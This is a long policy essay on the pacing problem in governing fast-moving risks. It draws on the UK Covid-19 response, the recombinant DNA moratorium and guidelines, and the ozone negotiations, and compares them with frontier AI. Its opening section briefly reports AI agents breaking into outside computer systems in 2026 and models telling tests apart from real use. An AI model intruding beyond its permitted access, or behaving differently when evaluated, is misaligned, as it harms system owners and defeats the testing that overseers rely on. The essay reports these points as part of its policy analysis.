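# Whether Governments Can Respond in Time to Fast-Moving AI Risks, and Why Officials Doubt Doomsday Warnings

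## How a warning becomes government action

Governments usually take years to regulate a technology. Officials gather evidence, legislators negotiate a law, and an agency then hires people to enforce it. The best artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report, which surveys the science. In 2026 it became a practical question whether governments can act in time on a danger from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the moment. That year, AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, broke into outside computer systems. In June a US government order took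 two Anthropic models offline. Many officials distrusted a wave of public warnings in September that AI could cause human extinction.

### From detection to enforcement

A government goes through six stages to remedy a danger: detecting it, believing it is real, putting it on the agenda, establishing legal authority to act, deciding what to do and enforcing the decision. The stages overlap, and governments sometimes go back a stage, but each has its own usual cause of delay.

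Detecting a danger from AI is slow mainly because companies hold the evidence. A developer knows what data went into a model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests. Outsiders see little of this, sometimes for good reasons such as security. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have more capable systems internally than any the public can use, and that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a careful tester may miss a dangerous ability. Evidence can also be scarce in an epidemic. In early 2020 Britain had too few tests and too little surveillance to see how far Covid-19 had spread, according to the *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the independent public body examining the British response.

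Figures alone may not convince officials that a threat is serious. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that around 12 March 2020, when Britain had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths, people could not picture how quickly repeated doubling would turn such small numbers into very large ones. Misplaced confidence did similar damage. Many people in government thought the country was well prepared for a pandemic, and the health department gave misleading assurances that it was.

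Even when officials believe in a danger, it must compete with their other priorities. Scientists have known the basic mechanism of greenhouse warming for more than a century, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, estimates that they confirmed its potential importance two to three decades before it reached the policy agenda. Concern about AI's risks often competes with the pursuit of AI itself, which governments increasingly regard as an economic and strategic prize. In January 2026 the Pentagon told its departments to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*, reads this directive as a sign that democracies are anxious about their own speed.

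The government then needs legal authority to act. An official without it must ask a legislature for it, and an official who has it may still have to consult. A US agency, for example, normally publishes a draft rule and considers the public's comments before the rule becomes binding. Firms can then sue, and courts may not rule quickly. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it because it might destroy the Earth. The court refused an interim order, and a spokesperson said that deciding the merits could take several years. Britain skipped most of this stage in 2020 because existing public health legislation allowed rapid action. In *Module 2 Report*, the Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, says this led to fragmented decisions, less scrutiny by Parliament and a confused public.

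Governments that have the power to act must still decide when to use it. By 12 March 2020 the policy of containing the virus had failed, but Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon it and preferred to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic. The Inquiry found that this was the wrong approach, according to Hugh Pym, the BBC's health editor. Because detection had failed weeks earlier, the other scientific experts did not know how widely the virus was spreading, so they had not advised a change either.

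At the last stage, enforcement, governments usually lack people who understand what they are policing. Bengio and colleagues report that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity even to engage with AI research. Unclear rules also make enforcement harder. In 2020 the public and the police could not always tell official advice from binding law, and in some cases enforcement became practically impossible or legally uncertain.

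### Why the right moment is hard to find

In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that regulators face a pacing problem when a technology changes faster than the rules that govern it, leaving some problems under outdated rules and others under none. Tekla Emborg, in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), illustrates the speed by noting that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half, and ChatGPT two months. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act addressed only systems with a specific purpose, so it left out the kind of model behind ChatGPT, which appeared the next year.

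Slowness had one benefit in that case. Legislators were still negotiating in late 2023, so they could debate whether the law should cover such models. A quicker process would have left them out. Deliberation often reveals risks that haste overlooks, as Enow notes, but this helps little when a danger takes only months to develop.

David Collingridge argued in a 1980 book that a technology is easiest to steer while its effects are unknown, and hard to change once they are known. This is called the Collingridge dilemma. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change the car's design or use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing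 them too. Collingridge concluded that people should stop trying to predict and should prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Croy makes the good objection that flexibility costs money, and nobody can judge how much of it to buy without the kind of forecast Collingridge rules out, one of how bad the mistakes will be. Croy thinks knowledge arrives gradually, so there is usually a middle period with some foresight and some control.

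The historical record supports Croy more than Collingridge. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes, although engineers could not fully calculate the risks in advance. Technically competent operators ran the dangerous equipment, much of it in a few facilities, and accidents were so widely dreaded that hardly anyone opposed strict controls in principle. Control came much more slowly where scientists had found a new way that something already in wide use caused harm, as with smog from car exhausts. The article puts AI in another difficult group, loosely defined technologies, where one name covers such different activities that a rule can easily restrict the wrong ones.

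Bengio and colleagues use a third term, the evidence dilemma, for the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late. It overlaps with Collingridge's dilemma, which concerns technology becoming too entrenched to change, but it also stresses the harm that people suffer while officials wait. Acting early has drawbacks too. For example, some governments decided which models to regulate by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers then found that they could improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers, so a capable model may fall below the threshold.

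### False alarms and missed alarms

Officials who must decide before the evidence is complete can make two kinds of mistake. They can act on a warning when the danger is absent or small (a false alarm), or they can ignore a correct warning or act on it too late (a missed alarm).

| | The danger is real | The danger is absent or small |
|---|---|---|
| **The government acts in time** | It prevents the harm, and little remains to prove that the harm was coming | False alarm: it pays for a precaution that nobody needed |
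| **The government does nothing, or acts too late** | Missed alarm: the harm arrives | Nothing happens, and people forget the warning |

Officials are easier to blame for acting on a false alarm than for missing a real one. After a false alarm, there is a signed and dated order, and the people it harmed can add up their losses. The harm from a missed alarm may be far greater, but it tends to come later and to have many possible culprits. An official can also say, often truthfully, that advisers and other governments made the same judgement. If the harm is large enough, blame does come, but it can take years. The Inquiry published its findings on the decisions of early 2020 in November 2025. Officials who act in time on a real danger get little credit because of the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention leaves no disaster to see and so makes the warning look mistaken.

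Even officials with good judgement will raise many false alarms. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, which will otherwise occur with probability p. The precaution's expected benefit exceeds its cost when p is greater than C/L. If the loss is a hundred times the cost, it is worth acting on any probability above 1%. An official who rightly acts on a series of 2% dangers will then raise a false alarm 49 times out of 50 on average. For AI, p is in dispute. Experts' extinction estimates (their stated probabilities that AI will kill all or nearly all humans by a given date) differ enormously.

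### What a week of delay costs

A problem that doubles every T days grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) during a delay of D days. The delay runs from the first sign of danger until the remedy takes effect, so a week lost in detection multiplies the problem by as much as a week lost in court.

Britain in March 2020 shows how much depends on T. According to a document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the chief medical officer told the prime minister on 18 March that London had 800 intensive-care beds, that Covid-19 patients occupied just over 100 of them, and that the beds would run out in 15 days. Going from 100 to 800 takes three doublings, and the document's assumed doubling time was five to six days. With a three-day doubling time, the beds would run out in nine days. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, testified later in 2020 that modellers had seen a three-day doubling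 time in the middle of March and that the official advice then changed. The blog post *Vallance vs Vallance vs SAGE* (2023) quotes this testimony and disputes his account of when the advisers knew.

By 20 March the government's modelling group had caught up. SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) gives a doubling time of three to five days for intensive-care cases and states that any new measure would take two to three weeks to affect admissions. London would therefore very likely run out of intensive-care beds by the end of the month even if ministers acted that day. It was already too late to prevent this when Covid-19 patients filled only about an eighth of those beds.

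In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), an epidemic modeller estimated with hindsight that the doubling time in mid-March was 3.7 to 4.2 days. At that rate, a week's delay multiplies infections by 3.2 to 3.7, compared with 2.2 at the six-day doubling time in the 18 March paper and 5 if the doubling time is three days.

Hallett's best-known finding is that if the lockdown of 23 March 2020 had begun a week earlier, England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, a fall of 48%. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) reports matching results. Its model gives 48,600 deaths with the actual date, 25,600 with a lockdown a week earlier and 132,800 with one a week later.

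Total deaths in the model do not change by the full factor of three or four, probably because some deaths depended little on the lockdown date. Infections in care homes, for instance, kept rising after lockdown began. The extra deaths do follow the formula. Waiting the week before 23 March added about 23,000 deaths, and waiting another week would have added about 84,000 more. The second figure is 3.7 times the first, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 3.7 days. A second modelling study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimates that acting a week earlier would have prevented 34,000 deaths by 1 June and cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

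Critics say the Inquiry relied too heavily on modelling. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argue that it presented speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average. This figure does not directly refute the estimate of 23,000 lives, because it averages the effects of many lockdowns rather than measuring the effect of one country's starting date. It does cast doubt on the assumption that the legal order, rather than people's own caution, brought infections down. If caution accounted for much of the fall, an earlier order would have saved fewer lives.

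The complaint about false certainty is fair too. Knock and colleagues' range for the earlier lockdown runs from 15,900 to 38,400 deaths, which Hallett did not mention when announcing the finding. They also warn that locking down earlier could have led to a larger second wave. It seems much safer to say that the delay increased deaths than to give any particular number.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

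Some AI abilities have also grown exponentially. Bengio and colleagues report that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and newer agents manage far longer ones. If task length triples each year, it doubles roughly every seven and a half months and grows ninefold in the two years that a fairly quick law might take.

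But the formula only calculates how much a quantity grows, and nobody has a quantity that tracks harm from AI. Twice as many infections mean roughly twice as many deaths a few weeks later, but an AI agent's danger does not rise in proportion to how long it can work. The extra ability may add no danger for a long time and then, past some threshold, a great deal. The growth is also not certain to continue. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, carry on at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

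The remedies also differ. In 2020 officials knew that keeping people apart would slow the virus, and even a late lockdown reduced infections. There is no comparable agreement about how to make a frontier model safe. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall them. AI looks easier to control in one respect, though. A lockdown needs tens of millions of people to cooperate, whereas few companies can afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model. If a government ordered one of them to switch off a model running on the company's own computers, the order could take effect within hours.

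Despite these differences, the same five questions apply to an epidemic, a chemical or an AI model: who warned, on what evidence, how long action took, what harm it did and what it achieved. In Britain in 2020, scientists gave the warning, based on signs that China had more serious cases than it officially reported and that the virus had already left the country. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) records that the government's scientific advisory group held its first precautionary meeting on 22 January. The lockdown followed 61 days later. Lockdowns disrupted childhood, delayed the diagnosis of other illnesses and did lasting damage to the economy. Hallett has no doubt that they also saved lives. The number is harder to determine because it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without them.

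## Recombinant DNA: scientists halt their own experiments, 1973–1980

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material that combines pieces from different organisms. They had no patients to point to, unlike the scientists who warned British ministers about Covid-19 in January 2020 and could cite cases in China. Their colleagues stopped the experiments anyway. The US government issued detailed safety rules in June 1976, three years after researchers first formally raised concerns.

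### A danger that nobody had seen

Some enzymes cut DNA at particular sites and leave "sticky" ends, which attach to matching ends on DNA from other species. A researcher can use these enzymes to insert a frog gene, for example, into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that replicates inside bacteria. *E. coli* bacteria that contain the plasmid will then copy the frog gene as they divide. If bacteria also make the protein that an inserted gene encodes, they can be used to produce substances such as insulin.

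But strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Researchers feared that a laboratory strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance, the ability to make a toxin, or genes that cause cancer.

The worry began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a cancer-causing monkey virus, into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the plan, as the historian Doogab Yi recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made such gene transfers far easier. Scientists began phoning Berg for materials, and when he asked about the hazards of their planned experiments, he found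 they had not considered them, according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history in the Science History Institute's magazine, Distillations.

### A letter and a pause

Boyer described the new method in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, and most of those present voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the conference, asked the academy only for a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines if they seemed necessary.

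The academy turned to Berg, whose committee went further. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to voluntarily put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would attach DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They also asked for an international meeting and for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. They conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

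Scientists universally observed this moratorium although nobody had the power to enforce it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, now wanted to resume work with or without rules, and objected that nobody could measure the risks. On the last night the lawyers explained that scientists might be personally liable for an accident. The historian Matthew Cobb, in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), gives another motive for agreeing to rules, which was participants' fear that the federal government would otherwise impose harsher ones.

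Nearly everyone endorsed the outcome. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed matching containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible, and sorted experiments into four levels. Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed only ordinary laboratory hygiene. DNA from warm-blooded animals needed moderate containment and a weakened host, because it might hide viruses that infect people. A few experiments, such as copying toxin genes, were still too dangerous to do at all. The organisers called these levels provisional and thought many of the hazards might prove smaller or less likely than they suspected.

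### Rules backed by research money

On 23 June 1976 NIH replaced the Asilomar recommendations with guidelines that it called stricter in its notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. P1 meant standard good practice, and P2 added a few precautions, such as not creating aerosols. A P3 laboratory kept its air pressure below that of its surroundings, so that air leaked in rather than out. P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving.

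The biological levels restricted which bacteria researchers could use. EK1 allowed the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK2 required a crippled version of K-12, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required researchers to confirm the crippled strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, took a legal risk by issuing the guidelines before completing the environmental study that federal law required, which could have taken years. He completed it 16 months later. As Fredrickson explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, scientists were becoming less willing to follow the Asilomar agreements, and some communities were threatening to regulate or ban the research. Opponents filed two lawsuits in May 1977, including one to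 halt all recombinant DNA research. The court ruled for the government in the other, which sought to block an experiment on the risks.

The guidelines were not law, but NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support. Other federal agencies soon agreed to require the same precautions of the researchers they funded. The government could therefore enforce the guidelines without an act of Congress, though NIH still had to find out when somebody broke them. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were trying to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they kept working with the resulting bacteria for about a month after discovering the breach. They eventually destroyed the bacteria, and the university investigated only after rumours had spread.

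### Thirty months to correct the rules

Fredrickson writes that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely E. coli K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. But NIH had not included a procedure for changing the rules. Its advisory committee began a revision in January 1977, and two public hearings and a long departmental review followed. The new version took effect in January 1979, 30 months after the first, although NIH had needed only 16 months to turn the Asilomar statement into the original guidelines.

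Later changes came faster because the 1979 version did include a procedure for revision. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, lists two relaxations in 1980 and one in July 1981, the third of which exempted research with *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80% of studies. Some scientists wanted to make the guidelines entirely voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

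For most experiments the warning seems to have been a false alarm. By early 1978 Berg could count more than 250 studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment. The precautions might have prevented harm in those studies, as the preparedness paradox suggests. The later record is better evidence because NIH had lifted most of the precautions. After three decades, no new epidemic germ had come out of the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The record is less informative about the most dangerous experiments, which scientists continued to avoid or contain.

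The precautions delayed some research and used a great deal of scientists' time. Fredrickson estimated that the controversy took up a third to a half of his working hours from 1976 to 1978. The effect on patients is harder to judge. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, so Boyer's new company, Genentech, had chemists build an artificial gene, which fell outside the restrictions. Bacteria carrying that gene produced insulin in 1978, so the rules may have affected how insulin was made more than they delayed it.

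### Cambridge decides and Congress does not

In 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a P3 laboratory that Harvard planned to build. The first was on the day NIH issued its guidelines. During the hearings, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. According to *Current Opinion*, from the activist scientists' group Science for the People, the council voted 5–4 on 7 July for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council later extended the moratorium by four months.

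The Cambridge City Council also set up a review board of ordinary residents, among them a physician, a clerk and a nun who worked as a nurse. None had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day, a local newspaper. They unanimously recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions, such as requiring each institution to write a manual of its procedures. The council passed this into law in February 1977, and even Vellucci voted for it. Eight other cities and two states eventually passed laws of their own.

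The city had taken seven months from its first vote. Congress took up the subject at about the same time but never passed a law. Senator Edward Kennedy had complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private, as Spivak, Cohen and Adashi note in *Germ Line Gene Editing*. In 1977 he proposed a national commission with a majority of non-scientists to license laboratories. His bill was one of 12 on the subject in the Congress of 1977–78. Another would have imposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison terms. Johnson reports that two of the 12 got through committee but neither reached the floor. Members disagreed about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones and about how far to trust scientists. A milder bill in 1980, which would have required private laboratories to notify the government of their work, also failed.

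Researchers did much to defeat the legislation. In *Legislative the Laboratories*, a newspaper article from the time, Sullivan noted the irony that people who had first sounded the alarm were now fighting the strictest provisions, because new findings had convinced them that the work could be safe. They had good reason to change their minds, but they also had an interest in avoiding regulation, and legislators could not easily tell how much each motive mattered. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, recalls that people took the moratorium as an admission of guilt because they assumed scientists would not otherwise accept limits.

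### Why it went quickly

The first restraint came 13 months after the Gordon Conference, and the federal rules came 23 months after that. Several things made this possible. In 1975 the field was small enough that a meeting of 150 people could plausibly commit most of it, whereas by 1980 NIH alone was funding more than 1,000 projects. The people raising the alarm were the leading researchers, who were asking to restrict their own work, so officials did not have to decide whether to believe outsiders. Fredrickson already had the authority to set conditions on grants, so the failure in Congress did not delay him.

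There was also little money at stake, though more than most participants at Asilomar knew. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months after both men signed the call for a moratorium. Berg found out shortly before the meeting and worried that publicity would derail it. Cobb thinks if the news had come out, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich. Boyer and an investor founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines appeared. If NIH had issued them a few years later, it would have faced an industry with products to defend.

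### Who decided, and what they left out

Asilomar's organisers kept the agenda narrow. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, excluded the genetic engineering of humans, which he thought would obscure the technical discussion, and the military uses of the technique. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control of the research, but did not. Alex Capron, one of the lawyers present, objected that society should weigh the risks against the benefits, and that scientists were not competent to do so alone.

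The organisers relied on a 1972 treaty banning biological arms to deal with the danger of weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty but had recently begun a large secret weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of its Asilomar delegation were involved. In June 1982 the NIH committee also left a weapons ban out of its guidelines because it considered the treaty broad enough. NIH's grant conditions could not have stopped the Soviet programme, but the episode shows how a group can set aside a serious danger because another institution appears to have dealt with it.

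Private firms also escaped the guidelines, which had no legal force over research that the government did not fund. The Department of Commerce's *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* confirmed this. Johnson says that most companies chose to comply. Voluntary compliance was probably enough while there were few companies and the danger proved small, but it would have been a poor safeguard against a serious danger.

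The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw a conflict of interest in NIH regulating the research it paid for. The government partly met this objection in December 1978 by adding 14 members to the advisory committee, six of them non-biologists. Fredrickson had doubted that laypeople could follow the science, but came to think they helped calm the politics.

Watson criticized the moratorium from the other side, calling it "a silly emotional response". Baltimore replied decades later that things would have gone much worse without it. Fredrickson conceded that people might one day see the affair as an aberration, but argued that uncertainty about a risk is itself a compelling reason for caution. Fredrickson's argument is the stronger one for 1974, when nobody had the evidence to justify Watson's confidence. But it does not excuse the two years NIH took to revise the guidelines after their faults had become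 clear.

### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 some 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers tried to correct the omissions of 1975 by inviting social scientists, activists, artists and Indigenous groups, and by putting biological weapons on the programme. The participants produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only 10% of them. *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a post on the blog Making Science Public, contrasts these sharply with the promise scientists made in 1975 about their own conduct, which NIH could turn into rules for everyone. Those who sign an entreaty ask other people to act but commit themselves to nothing that a regulator could adopt. The 1975 debate was therefore much easier to act on, though the wider one in 2025 may well have been fairer.

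Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, doubts that a response should be judged by how easy it was to act. He argues that scientists' self-regulation secured their autonomy in the short run but eventually led to distrust.

Several people compared the episode with AI. The historian Luis Campos, who helped to organise the anniversary meeting, sees AI as a similar predicament because it is a powerful and possibly hazardous technology about which experts disagree and keep changing their minds. Cobb, who is more pessimistic, thinks that people should debate a technology before it becomes commercial, and that large financial interests have already made it too late to do much to restrict AI.

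Cambridge offers some support for his point about timing. In the 1980s the city imposed stricter rules on companies than it had on universities, and the genetic engineering firm Biogen opened a laboratory there in 1983. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, says the established oversight was part of the appeal. Of the 130 biotechnology companies that now hold permits, most arrived after the rules were in place.

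## The ozone layer: a treaty before the science was settled, 1974–1990

Biologists warned about recombinant DNA before anyone had a product to sell, but chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had been in use for about four decades when two chemists warned in 1974 that they would damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers put CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam because they were cheap, nontoxic and nonflammable. The United States banned most CFC sprays within four years of the warning. Governments took 13 years to sign an international treaty to cut production, and they did so before scientists had proved that CFCs were destroying ozone.

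### A prediction from chemistry

Ozone is a form of oxygen that absorbs ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, many kilometres up. CFCs barely dissolve in rain and hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift upwards until, at 20 to 40 kilometres, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

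ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first destroys an ozone molecule, and the second releases the chlorine atom to destroy another.

In 1973, two scientists studying rocket exhaust described how chlorine destroys ozone, but they knew of little chlorine in the stratosphere. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, then identified a large source, CFCs. From laboratory measurements and a simple model of how air mixes, they estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. If output stayed constant, CFCs would build up until the amount breaking down each year equalled the amount produced, and the atmosphere would then hold 40 to 150 years' worth of production. It held about five years' worth at the time, so Molina and Rowland expected concentrations to reach 10 to 30 times the existing level.

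Molina and Rowland had no measurements of lost ozone. To gauge the danger, they relied on an earlier estimate that nitrogen oxides from high-flying aircraft would reduce ozone by 6%. They calculated that CFCs, at 1972 production rates, would eventually release about as many chlorine atoms as those aircraft would release nitrogen oxide molecules, and chlorine can destroy ozone more efficiently. They also warned that because CFCs rise slowly, any damage would probably keep growing for a while after people first observed it, even if emissions fell.

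### A quick ban, then seven years without controls

Press coverage between 1976 and 1978 put so many Americans off CFC sprays that the market collapsed before any regulation, according to a 2001 address by Benedick, the diplomat who later led the US ozone negotiations. On 17 March 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two other agencies banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential sprays. Sprays had made up over half of US CFC consumption, and the ban cut their use of CFCs by about 95% (EPA 1993). The ban was fairly easy to introduce because most sprays already used other propellants. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of the other two agencies, had expected it to affect a third to a half of the 2.4 billion cans sold each year.

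CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to restrict because they had no such ready replacement. In April 1980 the EPA announced plans to freeze all CFC production at 1979 levels, but it did not issue a rule limiting production until August 1988. One reason was that the danger seemed to shrink. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in November 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a university timeline. By March 1982 its estimate was 5 to 9%. Ronald Reagan, who favoured deregulation, had become president in the meantime, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the lower estimates caused.

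The *Los Angeles Times* article *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer* cites a widely accepted figure of 20,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States for each 1% of ozone lost. At that rate, even the lower estimate of a 5 to 9% loss would mean 100,000 to 180,000 extra cases every year.

Industry resisted too. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented about 500 American producers and users, opposed all controls until September 1986. Companies had even more influence in Europe. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) told the US Senate that executives often sat on official delegations, and that his team once found a European Community negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

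In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs because they had failed to agree on any. They called for scientific and economic workshops, followed by new talks to agree on controls in 1987 if possible.

Two months later, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably. Models had suggested that ozone would change little for at least another decade. By 1984 the ozone layer over Britain's Halley station was only about two-thirds as thick in spring as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Farman and his colleagues suggested that chlorine was responsible but could not yet prove it.

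| Date | Step | Time since previous step | Agreed cut in CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland's warning | | None |
| March 1978 | US spray ban | 3 years 9 months | About 95% of use in US sprays |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention | 7 years | None |
| May 1985 | Report of the Antarctic hole | 2 months | None |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | 2 years 4 months | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
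| June 1990 | London adjustments | 2 years 9 months | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |

### Hats, sunglasses and a hundredfold return

When formal talks resumed in December 1986, the United States proposed cutting CFCs by 95%. Several of Reagan's own officials objected. Paul Gigot, a White House Fellow, asked in a February 1987 memo whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down, and joked that the administration might end up allied with Germany's Green Party. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies tried to reopen basic questions about the evidence (National Security Archive, 2024). By April the US negotiators had retreated to a 50% cut.

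In May newspapers reported that Hodel had suggested a public awareness campaign encouraging people to use hats, sunglasses and sun cream, as an alternative to regulation. Environmentalists called it the "Ray-Ban Plan" and pointed out that these measures would not protect crops or fish. Hodel's spokesman replied that it was only one of several options the president ought to see.

The president's Council of Economic Advisers had meanwhile worked out the costs and benefits. In *Ozone Background Paper*, council member Moore (1987) used the EPA's risk assessment to calculate that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent 992,900 skin cancer deaths among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. He valued this at about $1.3 trillion, against a cost of at most $13 billion, a ratio of roughly 100 to 1. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives, valued at $106 billion. Moore thought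 this cut also appeared justified, although its ratio of benefits to costs was much smaller.

Hodel's proposal in effect challenged Moore's assumption that people would not change their behaviour, but the challenge was weak. Even if hats and sun cream had prevented nine in ten of the deaths, the first cuts would still have been worth about ten times their cost. Doubts about the science did not easily change the conclusion either. With benefits about 100 times the costs, the cuts were worth making unless the forecast had less than a 1% chance of being right, and few of the sceptics can have been that sure it was wrong. A better objection was that the forecasts ran for well over a century and took no account of medical progress.

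The economists were unlikely allies. In *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), talking points for a meeting with Reagan on 18 June, the Council of Economic Advisers admitted that it had at first been sceptical because environmentalists had too often been like "the boy who cried wolf". Earlier false alarms had damaged environmentalists' credibility with these officials, but a calculation the officials could check themselves restored some of it.

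The State Department made a different argument, that doing nothing was no longer an option. In 1977 Congress had given the EPA a standby power, meaning authority granted in advance for use when a stated condition is met. The EPA had to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and so endanger health or welfare. An environmental group had sued the agency, which now faced a court-ordered deadline to decide on new rules. Benedick (1987), in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, warned his superiors that if the talks failed, the United States might have to restrict its own companies while foreign competitors carried on. The Senate had just voted 80 to 2 for a treaty with automatic cuts of at least 50%.

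Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not have the answers. By 24 June he had initialled every option that both the State Department and the EPA supported. No other agency had agreed with them on the hardest question, whether a second cut of 30% should happen automatically. The memo he marked, from the cabinet-level Domestic Policy Council, lists six agencies that wanted a vote before the second cut and three that did not want one scheduled.

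Nobody knows exactly what persuaded him. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, gives economic arguments a significant role. Benedick credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by George Shultz, the secretary of state. The National Security Archive adds that the Iran-Contra scandal had left conservatives in the administration weak that month, and that Reagan had skin cancers removed in 1985 and 1987.

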